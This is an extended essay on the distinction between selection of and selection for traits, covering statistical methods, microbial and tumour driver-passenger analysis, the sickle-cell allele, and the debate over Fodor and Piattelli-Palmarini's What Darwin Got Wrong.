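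By Svensson's account, Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, wanted biologists to treat every selection gradient as a provisional hypothesis until an experiment had confirmed it. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) wrote that biologists had convincingly identified the targets of selection in only a few cases.

The missing factor can also be something that isn't inherited, such as food. A male bird that has eaten well may grow a long tail and also win more mates, even if the tail doesn't help him win them. A regression that omits the birds' condition would then wrongly indicate selection for long tails. Researchers can include condition only if they have measured it, which is seldom easy. Dobson, Pick and colleagues point out in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection* that the number of unknown factors like this in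 a wild population is in theory unlimited.

Dobson and colleagues propose a partial check for populations in which researchers measure the same individuals in several years. If a trait raises fitness, a given increase in the trait should bring the same increase in fitness in every comparison: between individuals, within one individual over time, and between years. But if plentiful food in some years makes animals both larger and more likely to survive, fitness will rise more steeply with size between years than in the other two comparisons. This difference suggests that the environment produces at least part of the association.

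A trait that affects fitness can still fail this check. Measurement error makes the gradient within individuals look too shallow. And if animals benefit from being larger than their neighbours, a year in which every animal is large brings no general rise in fitness, so the gradient between years should be zero even though size matters. Passing the check doesn't prove that a trait affects fitness either, since an unmeasured trait that always varied in step with it could be the real cause.

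Another approach uses the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness, which biologists can estimate if they know how the animals are related. A shared environment doesn't bias this estimate the way it biases an ordinary regression. But the approach cannot separate direct from indirect selection, because the genes that affect the trait may also affect another trait that affects fitness. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) therefore recommend using it alongside Lande and Arnold's method.

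A trait that causes fitness can also have a gradient of zero. Suppose deep beaks help finches survive only by enabling them to crack more seeds per hour, and a researcher includes both beak depth and cracking rate in the regression. Among birds that crack seeds at the same rate, depth makes no further difference to survival, so its gradient falls to zero even though depth is a cause of survival and not a passenger.

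Biologists analyze such chains with path analysis. They draw a diagram of what they think affects what, then estimate the strength of each arrow. Kingsolver and Schemske describe its use on radish plants, with success measured by the number of seeds a plant had fathered. The number of pollen grains had a small negative direct effect, but a rather large positive effect through the insects that visited the flowers. The estimates depend on the diagram being right, however, and a missing arrow causes the same problem as an unmeasured trait. Kingsolver and Schemske suggest using path analysis to find likely targets of selection, then testing them by experiment.

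The method also works only when individuals differ in the trait, a limit that better statistics cannot remove. If every animal in a population has a heart, no regression can show what hearts do for survival. Svensson reports a related complaint from the biologist Alan Grafen, who argued in 1988 that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know what a trait is good for. Grafen used the hindwing spots of the butterfly *Maniola jurtina* as an example, and suggested that biologists add or remove spots instead of measuring the natural variation in them.

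Svensson thinks Grafen drew the contrast too sharply. If the present number of spots is the best one, butterflies with more or fewer should do worse, and Lande and Arnold's method can detect that as well as a trend in one direction. This is a fair reply, but the method works only while butterflies still vary in their number of spots. The problem of unmeasured traits also remains. Svensson himself says that we cannot tell from statistics alone whether a trait causes fitness.

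### Changing one thing at a time

If male long-tailed widowbirds with longer tails get more mates, that might be because of the tails or because males that can grow them are in good condition. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson separated these explanations in 1982 by cutting the tail feathers of some males and gluing extra length onto others. The males with lengthened tails had greater mating success. Condition could not explain this, because Andersson had decided which males had long tails.

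Nobody can easily do the same with a finch's beak, so biologists look for evidence of how such a trait works. On Daphne Major, they watched the birds feed. Large-beaked *G. fortis* can crack or tear open the woody cases around the large seeds, and the smallest birds never try. These observations are good support for the gradient on beak depth because they show how depth could have kept birds alive. They are weaker support than an experiment would be, because the birds that crack large seeds are also heavier.

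With genes, experimenters can usually do better. Suppose two new mutations, *A* and *B*, have spread together through a culture of microbes. A researcher can build four strains, with neither mutation, with each one alone and with both, and measure how fast they grow. The invented growth rates below show four possible results, with the original strain set at 1:

| | Neither | Only *A* | Only *B* | Both |
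|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* helps, *B* does nothing | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| *A* helps, *B* does harm | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Either is enough | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Only the pair helps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

In the first two cases, *B* is a passenger. To show this, the researcher has to remove each mutation separately from the double strain. Growth falls without *A* but not without *B*. The researcher needs all four strains because of the other two cases. Where either mutation is enough, removing just one doesn't change growth, so someone who stopped there would take both for passengers. Growth falls only when both are removed. Where only the pair helps, adding either mutation alone to the original strain has no effect, and someone who stopped there would make the same mistake. The same reasoning applies when researchers disable parts of a trained neural network.

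Growth rates alone do not always show which mutation was selected for. If either *A* or *B* gives the full advantage by itself, the answer depends on which arose first. If *A* did, *B* added nothing when it later appeared in a cell that already had *A*, so *B* was a passenger, even though it would have worked without *A*. Frozen samples from earlier generations can show the order in which the mutations arose.

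However, the spread of one favourable mutation can overlap with the spread of the next. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* (2015) describes an experiment in which mutations accumulated unusually fast. Genomes that were becoming more common gained further favourable mutations before they had taken over the population.

Laboratory microbes produce many passengers because the cells in most such experiments do not exchange DNA, as *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* notes. Geneticists who sequenced 40 populations of yeast over 1,000 generations found that mutations usually rose in groups, with favourable mutations often accompanied by others of no obvious benefit. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that groups of mutations often rose to high frequency and then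 disappeared because another group outcompeted them. A favourable mutation can therefore fail because of the other mutations in its group, or because a rival group contains better ones.

Building a strain for every mutation in a group is slow. Yeast can also reproduce sexually, so researchers can instead cross an evolved strain with its ancestor. Recombination gives the offspring new combinations of the mutations, and the offspring then compete. A mutation that helps becomes more common whatever it is combined with, while a neutral passenger does not. The reasoning is the same as in Lande and Arnold's regression, except that the experimenter has already broken up the correlations between mutations.

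If mutations in the same gene spread in many populations that started out identical, they probably helped. A passenger spreads because it happens to share a genome with a favourable mutation, so the same one is unlikely to spread twice. But a long gene will collect more mutations than a short one by chance alone, so recurrence has to be compared with the number of mutations the gene would have collected without selection. A mutation that helped may also have occurred in only one population, so a lack of recurrence does not show that it was a passenger.

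### Drivers and passengers in tumours

A tumour grows from a cell that has acquired mutations that let it divide when it should not. Tumour cells do not recombine their genomes, so the cell's other mutations are copied along with these. Cancer researchers call a mutation a driver if it helps the cell survive or multiply, and a passenger if it was merely in the same cell. There is selection of both drivers and passengers, but selection for drivers only.

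Researchers can't rerun a patient's tumour with one mutation removed, but they have sequenced thousands of tumours, each a separate run of much the same process. In *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (2017), Martincorena, Raine and colleagues analysed 7,664 tumours of 29 types using dN/dS, a test they adapted from the study of evolution in species.

The test relies on the fact that some one-letter mutations in DNA leave the protein unchanged, because several three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid. Biologists call these mutations synonymous, and those that do change the protein nonsynonymous. Since synonymous mutations rarely affect the cell, researchers use their number to estimate how often mutations occur in a gene when selection plays no part. They then calculate how many nonsynonymous mutations to expect if those had no effect either. The ratio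 dN/dS is the observed number of nonsynonymous mutations divided by the expected number.

Suppose that chance alone would produce three nonsynonymous mutations in a gene for every synonymous one. A set of tumours with 100 synonymous mutations in the gene should then have 300 nonsynonymous ones. If it has 600, dN/dS is 600/300, or 2. The 300 extra mutations are there because the cells that had them multiplied more than other cells. A ratio of 1 means there is no excess or shortage, and a ratio below 1 means selection has removed some nonsynonymous mutations.

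If selection has removed hardly any nonsynonymous mutations, the share of them that are drivers is (dN/dS − 1) divided by dN/dS. Martincorena and colleagues found a dN/dS of 1.95 for 369 known cancer genes in 689 breast cancers, which implies that about 49% of the nonsynonymous mutations in those genes are drivers. The calculation estimates how many mutations are drivers but does not identify which ones.

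Most of the difficulty is in estimating the expected number of mutations. How often a letter of DNA mutates depends on what it changes into, the letters on either side of it and which strand of the gene it is on. Martincorena and colleagues used a model with 192 mutation rates to allow for this, but needed a more detailed one for melanoma, where more distant letters also affect the rate. They also had to exclude variants that the patients had inherited. Selection has been removing harmful inherited variants for many generations, so a few inherited variants counted among the tumour's own mutations would falsely suggest selection against mutations in the tumour.

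Across all genes, the average tumour had about four drivers among its coding substitutions, which are one-letter changes in the parts of genes that specify proteins. The average was below one in thyroid and testicular cancers and above ten in endometrial and colorectal cancers. About 99% of coding substitutions seemed to have accumulated as if neutral. The count of four excludes small insertions and deletions of DNA, which added about 0.7 drivers per tumour in the known cancer genes alone.

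Martincorena and colleagues could compare part of this with an independent count. Other researchers had examined the mutations in 560 breast cancers by hand and marked 579 mutations in a list of 723 genes as likely drivers. For the same tumours and genes, dN/dS gave an estimate of 669, with a range of about 508 to 815. The agreement is reassuring, particularly as the hand count was meant to be conservative. But about half of all the drivers lay outside the 369 known cancer genes, and there was no independent count to check those against.

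A mutation in a cancer gene can be a driver or a passenger. In the genes *ARID1A*, *RB1* and *APC*, more than 95% of the mutations that cut the protein short were drivers, but most of those that replaced one amino acid with another were passengers. In *TP53*, more than 95% of the replacements were drivers as well. A mutation may also help a cell in one tissue but not another, just as the finches' beaks helped only in certain surroundings. About 90% of the replacements in the gene *PTEN* were drivers in breast cancer, but in one common type of kidney cancer such replacements were no more frequent than expected by chance.

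The passengers are harder to characterise than the drivers. Martincorena and colleagues estimated that selection had removed fewer than one coding substitution per tumour on average, and concluded that cancer cells tolerate nearly all such substitutions. One reason they give is that cells have two copies of most genes, so a fault in one copy often does little. Where a tumour had only one copy of an essential gene left, selection had removed about a third of the mutations that cut the protein short.

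*Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference* (2022) reports selection against passengers in tumours with few mutations, and argues that earlier studies missed it because they averaged those tumours with others that had many more. In Hill–Robertson interference, linked mutations obstruct selection on one another. The more mutations a cell has, the less selection can act on any one of them separately, so harmful passengers build up.

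The two studies disagree about how much harm the passengers do, but less about how a harmful passenger could persist. Martincorena and colleagues themselves list hitchhiking with drivers among the reasons selection removes so few mutations. Like the zebras' vulnerability, a mutation that slightly slows a cell's growth can still spread with a driver that speeds growth up by more. A ratio near 1 shows that selection has not removed the passengers, but they could still be harmful, so it is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it looks.

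## When does a trait count as a cause of fitness?

Biologists studying finches, yeast and tumours look for traits that cause reproductive success, but their methods do not settle what makes a trait a cause. Often this makes no difference. On any reasonable account of causation, a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping, not by thumping. But when a trait helps some of the organisms that have it and harms others, whether it was selected for or only rode along with other traits depends on what we mean by a cause.

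### The unanimity condition

Sober drew on a probabilistic theory of causation, on which a cause makes its effect more likely. The simplest form of the theory fails because it doesn't account for common causes. People with yellow fingers, for example, are more likely than others to get lung cancer, but only because smoking causes both. As Sober notes, such a theory can wrongly count something as a cause when it is merely correlated with the effect. The remedy is to compare individuals who are alike in the other factors that matter, as in Lande and Arnold's method.

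Philosophers call each combination of the other relevant factors a background context. Under the unanimity condition, a cause must raise the chance of its effect in at least one background context and lower it in none.

Resistance to disease in Sober's zebras passes this test because it raises fitness in both fast and slow animals. Vulnerability to disease fails the test, even in the herd where it becomes more common.

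The condition applies to populations, not to single cases. According to Sober, smoking's being a positive causal factor in a man's population is neither necessary nor sufficient for smoking to have caused his heart attack. Similarly, there can be selection for long legs in a pack of wolves even if one wolf died because its long legs caught in a fence.

John Dupré thought the condition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* gives his 1984 counterexample, a very rare gene that makes smoking lower the risk of lung cancer in people who have it. If such a gene existed, smoking would not count as a cause of lung cancer under the condition, because it would lower the risk in one background context, but hardly anyone who discovered the gene would conclude that.

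Dupré suggested asking instead whether smoking raises the chance of cancer in a fair sample, one that represents the population without bias. A very rare gene would barely affect the result. Ellery Eells defended the unanimity condition in 1987, and Dupré (1990) defended the objection and the alternative against Eells. A supporter of unanimity can always say, accurately, that smoking causes cancer in people without the gene and prevents it in people with it, but this gives up the general statement that smoking causes cancer, which seemed true.

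### The sickle-cell allele

The sickle-cell haemoglobin allele raises fitness in some contexts and lowers it in others. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the allele are fitter than people with two copies or none. Biologists call this heterozygote advantage. A heterozygote is an organism with two different alleles of a gene.

Sober and Lewontin discussed such cases in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) while arguing against the view, popularized by George Williams and Richard Dawkins, that selection acts on single genes. One argument for that view is that biologists can calculate an average fitness for any allele and use it to predict whether the allele will spread. Sober and Lewontin accepted the calculation but denied that it shows what causes the change in the allele's frequency.

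Let *A* be the ordinary allele and *S* the sickle-cell allele, with these illustrative fitnesses:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| *AA* | 0.9 |
| *AS* | 1.0 |
| *SS* | 0.1 |

Suppose *S* has a frequency of *q* and people choose partners without regard to this gene. The other allele in a person with *S* is then a second *S* with probability *q*, and *A* with probability 1 − *q*. The average fitness of each allele is

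*S*: 0.1*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.9*q*

*A*: 1.0*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 + 0.1*q*.

When *S* is at 2%, its average fitness is 0.982 and that of *A* is 0.902, so *S* spreads. At 20%, *S* has an average of 0.82 and *A* has 0.92, so *S* becomes rarer. The two averages are equal at 10%, and there the frequency settles. (If malaria were worse and *AA* had a fitness of 0.8, it would settle at about 18%, as in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.)

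The fitness of each genotype is the same at 2% as at 20%, and a copy of *S* does the same thing in the body. The only difference is how often *S* is paired with another *S*, so Sober and Lewontin regard the allele's average fitness as an artefact of the calculation. Replacing an *A* with an *S* raises fitness by 0.1 if the other allele is *A*, but lowers it by 0.9 if the other allele is *S*. The allele therefore fails the unanimity condition. The genotype *AS* passes, because people with it are fitter than people with either alternative. So Sober and Lewontin say there is selection for the genotype, not the single allele.

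The averages can also hide selection altogether. When *S* has a frequency of 10%, both alleles have an average fitness of 0.91, although people with different genotypes die at very different rates. In an extreme case, *AA* and *SS* are both always fatal. All surviving parents are then *AS*, and on average half of their offspring die each generation, yet the two alleles have equal average fitness and each stays at 50%.

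By Sober and Lewontin's test, there is no selection for *S*, even while it is rare and selection is making it more common. This awkwardly makes *S* a passenger, like a neutral allele of a neighbouring gene that spreads along with it. But *S* alters haemoglobin in a way that protects people from malaria, while the neighbouring allele does nothing. The test puts both in the same class, although the word "passenger" should apply only to the neighbouring allele.

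Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher gave the gene-centred reply in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They treat the other allele as part of an allele's environment, so there is selection for *S* when it is paired with *A* and selection against *S* when it is paired with another *S*. Deep beaks likewise helped the finches of Daphne Major in one drought and harmed them in another, and nobody concludes that beak depth is never a cause of survival. In a wood with both dark and pale tree trunks, dark wings hide moths on some trunks and expose them on others. The unanimity condition would rule out selection for dark wings in that wood, even though they save moths on the dark trunks.

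The reply shows that an allele can be a cause of fitness in cases of heterozygote advantage, but not that selection acts on alleles instead of genotypes. Working out how often *S* occurs in each of its two environments requires knowing how common the genotypes are, so the gene-centred description uses the same information as the genotypic one, in another form.

The importance of this dispute depends partly on how often heterozygotes are fittest. According to H1 Connect (2012), a service on which scientists review published papers, a theoretical study of 2011 suggested that a temporary form of heterozygote advantage may be very common, though biologists had for decades considered heterozygote advantage a rare oddity. The study used Fisher's geometric model, which represents an organism as a point some distance from the best possible set of traits, and a mutation as a step in some direction.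 Suppose an organism is 10 units from the best point. If one copy of a mutation moves it 8 units closer, it ends up 2 units away, but two copies move it 16 units, so it overshoots by 6. Such a mutation spreads at first but stops before it replaces the original version of the gene. If this happens often, many ordinary favourable mutations would fail the unanimity condition and so would not count as selected for, which is a reason not to use that condition as the test.

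### Which features count?

Sober's definition also assumes that there is a fact about which of an organism's features contribute to its fitness. The philosopher Tim Lewens has argued that there is no principled way to identify them. Suppose lightning kills a zebra standing under a tree. Its position affected its survival, so if position counts as a trait, there was selection against standing under that tree. Almost every death depends on some such difference between the animal that died and those that lived. If all these differences count as traits, every chance death is a case of selection rather than drift.

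Jeler agrees that a definition of selection needs a rule here, and proposes one that allows three kinds of trait. The first is a property of the organism itself, such as leg length. The second is a relation to the surroundings that such properties bring about. Standing under trees would qualify if some zebras inherited a liking for shade. The third is how an organism's own properties compare with those of others in the population, such as being the tallest. The zebra was under the tree by accident, so its position there is none of these, and its death is drift.

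This rule handles the lightning well but answers only part of Lewens's objection. A wolf's leg length, muscle strength and running speed all qualify as causes of fitness, and speed depends on the other two. The rule leaves open whether to count them as three contributions to fitness or one. This hardly matters for most traits that ride along, since the heart's thump contributes nothing however one divides up the rest of the animal. It matters more when working out how much each trait contributes to an organism's fitness.

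### Is selection a cause at all?

In 2002, two papers went further and denied that natural selection is a cause of evolution: *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, by Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, and *The Trials of Life*, by Denis Walsh, Lewens and Ariew. Matthen and Ariew separate two things that biologists call fitness. One is how well an organism's traits equip it to survive and reproduce, which affects what happens to it. The other is the rate at which a type is expected to grow as a share of the population, which summarises many births and deaths. On their view, once those births and deaths have occurred, the population has already changed, and selection is not a further cause acting on it.

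Walsh, Lewens and Ariew contrast a falling feather with a sample of coins. Gravity and the wind both act on the feather, and a physicist can work out what each contributes to its path. But if someone draws ten coins from a box in which half lie heads up, and six are heads, no force pulled the result towards five and no second force pushed it up to six. Five is the expected number, and the extra head is a deviation from it. They hold that selection is like the expected result and drift is like the deviation.

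Walsh, Ariew and Matthen set out the mature form of this view in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (2017). They accept that mathematical models explain and predict population change, but deny that the models identify its causes. They argue that selection and drift are parts of a statistical description, not separate causes that each produce a share of the result.

Most of Sober's distinction is compatible with this view. Jeler points out that Walsh and his co-authors accept the process Darwin described, in which organisms differ in their ability to survive and reproduce and some lineages grow as a result. They can therefore agree that pumping kept animals alive and thumping did not. But they would have to reject the claim that selection for pumping acted on the population as a whole. They would presumably also have to interpret Arnold's percentages for garter snakes as dividing up a statistical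 pattern rather than the responsibility for it.

Defenders of the causal view reply that a statistical summary can also be a cause. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its molecules, yet raising it in a sealed container raises the pressure. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber made a similar case in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution* (2005), using a 1950s experiment on fruit flies. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky had started some populations with 4,000 flies and others with 20, all with the same mixture of two chromosome types. The populations with 20 founders ended up differing from one another more than those with 4,000 did. Since the experimenters changed the result by changing the number of founders, Reisman and Forber concluded that drift is a cause of evolution, and they argued the same for selection.

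The causal side has the stronger argument here, at least if a cause is something one can alter in order to alter its effect. A supporter of the statistical view can answer that the experimenters changed the result only by changing what happened to individual flies. But heating a gas also works only through its molecules, and temperature still affects pressure. Sober's definition of selection for a trait requires a weaker claim than the causal side makes, namely that the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

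### Causes as things one could alter

In James Woodward's detailed account of this idea of causation, a trait causes fitness if we could change fitness by changing the trait, without affecting fitness in any other way. Sober's test of muffling a heart follows the same reasoning, and Andersson used it when he cut and lengthened the widowbirds' tails.

On this account, the sickle-cell allele is a cause of fitness at every frequency. With the fitnesses above, replacing *S* with *A* in an *AS* child would lower the child's fitness from 1.0 to 0.9, and replacing one *S* with *A* in an *SS* child would raise it from 0.1 to 1.0. Replacing a neutral neighbouring allele would not change fitness, so this account distinguishes *S* from its neutral neighbour, which the unanimity condition did not do. But the direction of the effect depends on the child's other allele, so anyone claiming selection for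 *S* has to name the context or specify an average.

A trait can have large effects on reproductive success that average to zero. Jeler considers traits under opposing selection, such as one that increases reproductive success in one sex and reduces it in the other. If the two effects cancel, there is no selection under a definition that requires differences in overall fitness. Jeler therefore requires only that the trait be a contributing cause, one that affects reproductive success by at least one route, even if its effects by other routes cancel this out.

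This is a better test of whether selection acts on a trait than unanimity is, but it is more permissive. A trait that harms nearly all its bearers and helps a few would pass. To find out whether the trait spread because of its own effects, a biologist still has to know how often it helped, how often it harmed and by how much. The account also assumes that the trait can be changed on its own, at least in thought. We can imagine a heart that beats silently, but for some pairs of traits it is hard to say what changing one without the other would mean.

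## Is there a fact about which of two inseparable traits was selected for?

Sober says that in a population where the same animals pump blood and make a thumping noise, there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a cognitive scientist, argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection cannot favour one of two coextensive traits over the other. They were atheists and accepted that all living things share ancestors, but they disputed that natural selection explains how species come to have their traits.

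### The architect and the breeder

Fodor had published an early version of the argument in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, October 2007). He took an example from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Arches that hold up a dome have roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Anyone who builds the arches gets the spandrels too, so the two are coextensive. Fodor asked what makes it true that the arches are there for a reason and the spandrels just came along. He answered that an architect had the dome in mind.

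Experimenters bred silver foxes for tameness over some thirty generations, and the foxes also came to have floppy ears, short curly tails and piebald coats. We can ask the breeders which trait they were selecting for, but we can't ask natural selection, because it has no mind. Fodor thought that Darwin, who modelled natural selection on breeding, had overlooked this difference.

Tim Lewens replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that Fodor's own account of the foxes did not depend on what the breeders had in mind. Fodor had written that curly tails do nothing for a fox's fitness and are merely linked to tameness. That is a claim about what causes foxes to reproduce, and we can make the same kind of claim about wild animals.

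A breeder's intentions can also be a poor guide to which trait was selected for. Suppose a grower wants sweeter apples but chooses which trees to propagate by how red the fruit is. Redness then gets a tree propagated, whatever the grower hoped for. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, treats breeders as just one kind of environment in which some inherited traits do better than others, and a hungry predator as another.

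### Why the claim is intensional

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini put the problem in terms from the philosophy of language. As Godfrey-Smith explains in *It Got Eaten* (2010), a sentence is intensional if replacing one of its terms with another that refers to the same things can turn it from true to false. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same object, but Bob may think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is.

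"Selection for" is intensional, because "there was selection for pumping" can be true while "there was selection for thumping" is false. Any claim about the average fitness of the pumpers is also true of the thumpers, so "selection of" is not intensional.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought this was fatal because beliefs, desires and intentions are the standard examples of intensional states, and only minds have them. In their *Update for the paperback edition* of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they argue that natural selection can respond only to correlations between traits and fitness. Two coextensive traits have the same correlation with fitness, so in their view nothing in the process could favour one over the other.

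However, as Sober pointed out in 2008, causal claims are intensional too. Suppose the heaviest skater on a pond is also the only one in a red coat, and the ice breaks under her. It broke because she was heavy, not because she was wearing red, although "the heaviest skater" and "the skater in red" refer to the same person. This causal claim is intensional even though no mind is involved in breaking the ice. If "selection for pumping" means that pumping caused animals to survive and reproduce better, it is intensional in the same way.

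### The argument in four premises

Sober reconstructed the argument in 2010 as follows, where T and T* are any two coextensive traits:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true.
2. If they are true, then either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for.

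It follows that there is never selection for T but not for T*.

For the heart, the counterfactual is roughly that if pumping and thumping had not gone together, pumping would have spread and thumping would not have. Sober accepts the first and third premises. He thinks that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini failed to establish the fourth, and that their own examples cast doubt on the second.

### Are there laws about selection for?

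They deny that there are such laws mainly because a trait's value depends so heavily on circumstances. Being big helps some animals and being small helps others. Fodor allowed that a law can have exceptions when something interferes, but he did not think the value of size followed a general rule with exceptions. In a passage from his *Against Darwinism* (2008) that Sober quotes, he sees no reason to prefer the generalisation that small is better than big to its opposite. He compared being selected for with getting rich, which people manage through inheritance, cleverness, luck or highway robbery. A general theory of getting rich seems unlikely, and he thought the same of a general theory of being selected for.

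Sober replied that both generalisations about size leave out the environment. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the masses of the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. A law about *selection for* likewise has to include the circumstances that matter. Ventura makes a similar point in *Against Fodor*. A dark fruit fly may be fitter than a pale one only against dark leaves, but if that holds whenever the environment is the same, we can generalise about it.

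Sober's example of such a law is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 80 males and 20 females has 100 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 100/80 = 1.25 offspring and the females average 100/20 = 5. A parent in the previous generation that had only daughters would therefore average four times as many grandchildren as one that had the same number of sons. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, there is selection for producing daughters. With 20 males and 80 females, there would be selection for producing sons.

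The model therefore supports counterfactuals, as the argument requires a law to do. It also shows how a trait can ride along. Suppose every parent that produces only daughters also has a spotted coat, and the spots affect nothing. The spots will spread, but the parents' advantage comes entirely from the shortage of females.

Sober regards Fisher's result as a mathematical truth, and some philosophers hold that laws must be empirical. But if those philosophers are right, the second premise is false, because a model that isn't a law can still support the counterfactuals.

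In the update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that the law of gravity needs terms only for masses and distances, not for the moon or the sun, whereas a law of evolution would need a term for every kind of creature and environment. They conceded that they had not ruled out such a law, but thought its probability was close to nil. This would be a good objection to a single law that predicted the fitness of any trait anywhere, but it doesn't work against Fisher's model, which has no terms for particular kinds of animal and applies to any population that meets its conditions. As Sober noted, Fodor himself had argued in 1975 that the higher-level sciences can have laws about properties that take many different physical forms.

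They also objected that mathematical models do not reveal causes. That is true of some models, but Fisher's does identify a cause. Parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren because members of that sex have more offspring on average.

A further demand was that a theory of selection must state what all adaptations have in common. Sober agreed that there is little of substance to say about that, but denied that a theory needs it. Physics has separate laws for how masses produce gravitational forces and how charges produce electrical ones, which Sober calls source laws. It also has a common set of laws for what forces do once they exist, which he calls consequence laws. Fisher's model is a source law of evolution because it describes circumstances that give rise to selection.

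Consequence laws need not mention which trait was selected for. Suppose animals interact in pairs, and each altruist raises its partner's fitness by *b* and lowers its own by *c*. Let *r* be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish animal's partner is one. On average, altruists receive *rb* more than selfish animals do and lose *c*, so altruism will probably spread if *r* > *c*/*b*. If *b* is four times *c*, *r* has to be more than 0.25. The rule predicts that altruism and any trait found in exactly the same animals will spread, without specifying which trait is responsible. So the theory could explain some changes in populations even if there were no facts about which traits were selected for.

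### Does it take a mind or a law?

Ventura reports that two of Fodor's critics, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Daniel Dennett, partly agreed with Fodor that explanations in evolutionary biology do not work by citing general laws. They could accept the fourth premise and reject the second.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini wrote that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain made the field too muddy for a cavalry charge. They thought this could be true even if there are no laws about mud or battles. Sober asked why it could not likewise be true that hearts spread because they pumped blood, even if there are no laws about selection for. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that a claim about a single event supports no counterfactuals except that the same effects would follow if exactly the same thing happened again. That is hard to believe, because anyone who thinks Napoleon lost because of the mud presumably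 also thinks that dry ground would have improved his chances.

In Fodor's 2008 version of Sober's toy, the round marbles are red, the square ones are other colours, and the holes are round. Fodor accepted that there is a fact about what this toy selects for. He agreed that it sorts by shape and not by colour, and he thought the structure of the mechanism made this so. But that structure is neither a mind nor a law about selection. Sober replied that if a mechanism is enough to settle what is selected for in the toy, it should be enough in nature.

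By 2010 Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had two objections to the toy. One was that we understand the toy because we know how it works inside, whereas Darwinians have to explain selection by the organism's environment. Sober answered that the toy is no different, since its result depends on how the balls fit the holes.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that what a sieve selects for depends on what its user wants. Cooks sieve flour to get the smallest particles, while prospectors pan for gold to get the largest. Sober had never denied this. The toy selects for size and not for colour whether its user wants the small marbles or the large ones, and in nature survival and reproduction determine what counts as success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini then wrote that one might equally say the toy sorts by colour, although a page earlier they had said that what it does to the marbles does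 not depend on their colour.

### What selection does not have to notice

They also argue, without appealing to laws, that whether a trait was selected for or rode along depends on counterfactuals, and that what merely might have happened cannot affect what does happen. Lewens had suggested dyeing polar bears green to see whether their colour matters to their survival. Fodor replied that we can run such an experiment but natural selection can't.

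Godfrey-Smith answers this with the example of a single death. Suppose that in some animals a conspicuous outer colour always occurs with a certain colour in an internal part that nobody sees. A predator spots one of these animals and eats it. The animal died because of its outer colour, and its inner colour was irrelevant. We can establish this by looking at how predators find their prey, without any theory of evolution. The same can be true of a thousand such deaths, and then there is selection against the outer colour but not the inner one.

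The counterfactuals follow from these facts. The predator reacted to the outer colour, so the animal would have died whatever colour it was inside, and nothing in nature had to consider other inner colours for this to be true.

Biologists use experiments to find out which trait was the cause, but selection for that trait doesn't depend on the experiments. A researcher who muffles a heart learns that its noise makes no difference to the animal, which was already true before the experiment. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted this reasoning outside biology. They wrote that if someone gets tipsy on whiskey with ice, one can find the cause by trying the whiskey without the ice and then the ice without the whiskey. Sober replied that one cannot accept this and reject "selection for," because it is a causal relation like any other.

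### Did the critics misread the book?

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher reviewed *What Darwin Got Wrong* in the *Boston Review* in 2010. They took it to claim that when traits are correlated, there is no fact about which of them causes greater reproductive success. They ended by regretting that the book was "so cavalier in its treatment of a serious science" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Two philosophers review What Darwin Got Wrong*, 2010).

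Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied in the same magazine that they had never denied such facts. They had given a whole chapter to how people separate causes from correlates. In their update for the paperback edition, they said the view that Block and Kitcher had attributed to them was preposterous. They claimed that the theory of natural selection cannot specify a mechanism by which selection could distinguish causes of fitness from traits that merely accompany them.

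They made the same complaint about a review by the philosopher Samir Okasha, in a letter that Cobb (2010) reprints in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"*. In the letter, they compared Darwin to a stockbroker who advises them to buy low and sell high but won't tell them how.

They were right about Block and Kitcher's charge, at least if the book is read in the light of these replies. But Sober had made a different charge, that they denied there can be *selection for* one of two coextensive traits and not the other, and he could quote passages in which they seem to deny it. Fodor rejected this charge too, in a recorded conversation with Sober in March 2010, and said that the main thesis was that there can be no theory of selection for.

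The dispute therefore depends on whether selection for a trait requires anything more than the trait causing reproductive success. Sober and Godfrey-Smith think no further mechanism is needed. On their view, once pumping has caused animals to leave more offspring, there has been selection for pumping.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the theory empty. Darwinians explain why a trait was selected for by pointing out that it causes reproductive success. If the two are the same thing by definition, that explains nothing, just as John's being unmarried does not explain why he is a bachelor. (In the letter about Okasha's review they had been willing, "for present purposes", to let the connection be true by definition.)

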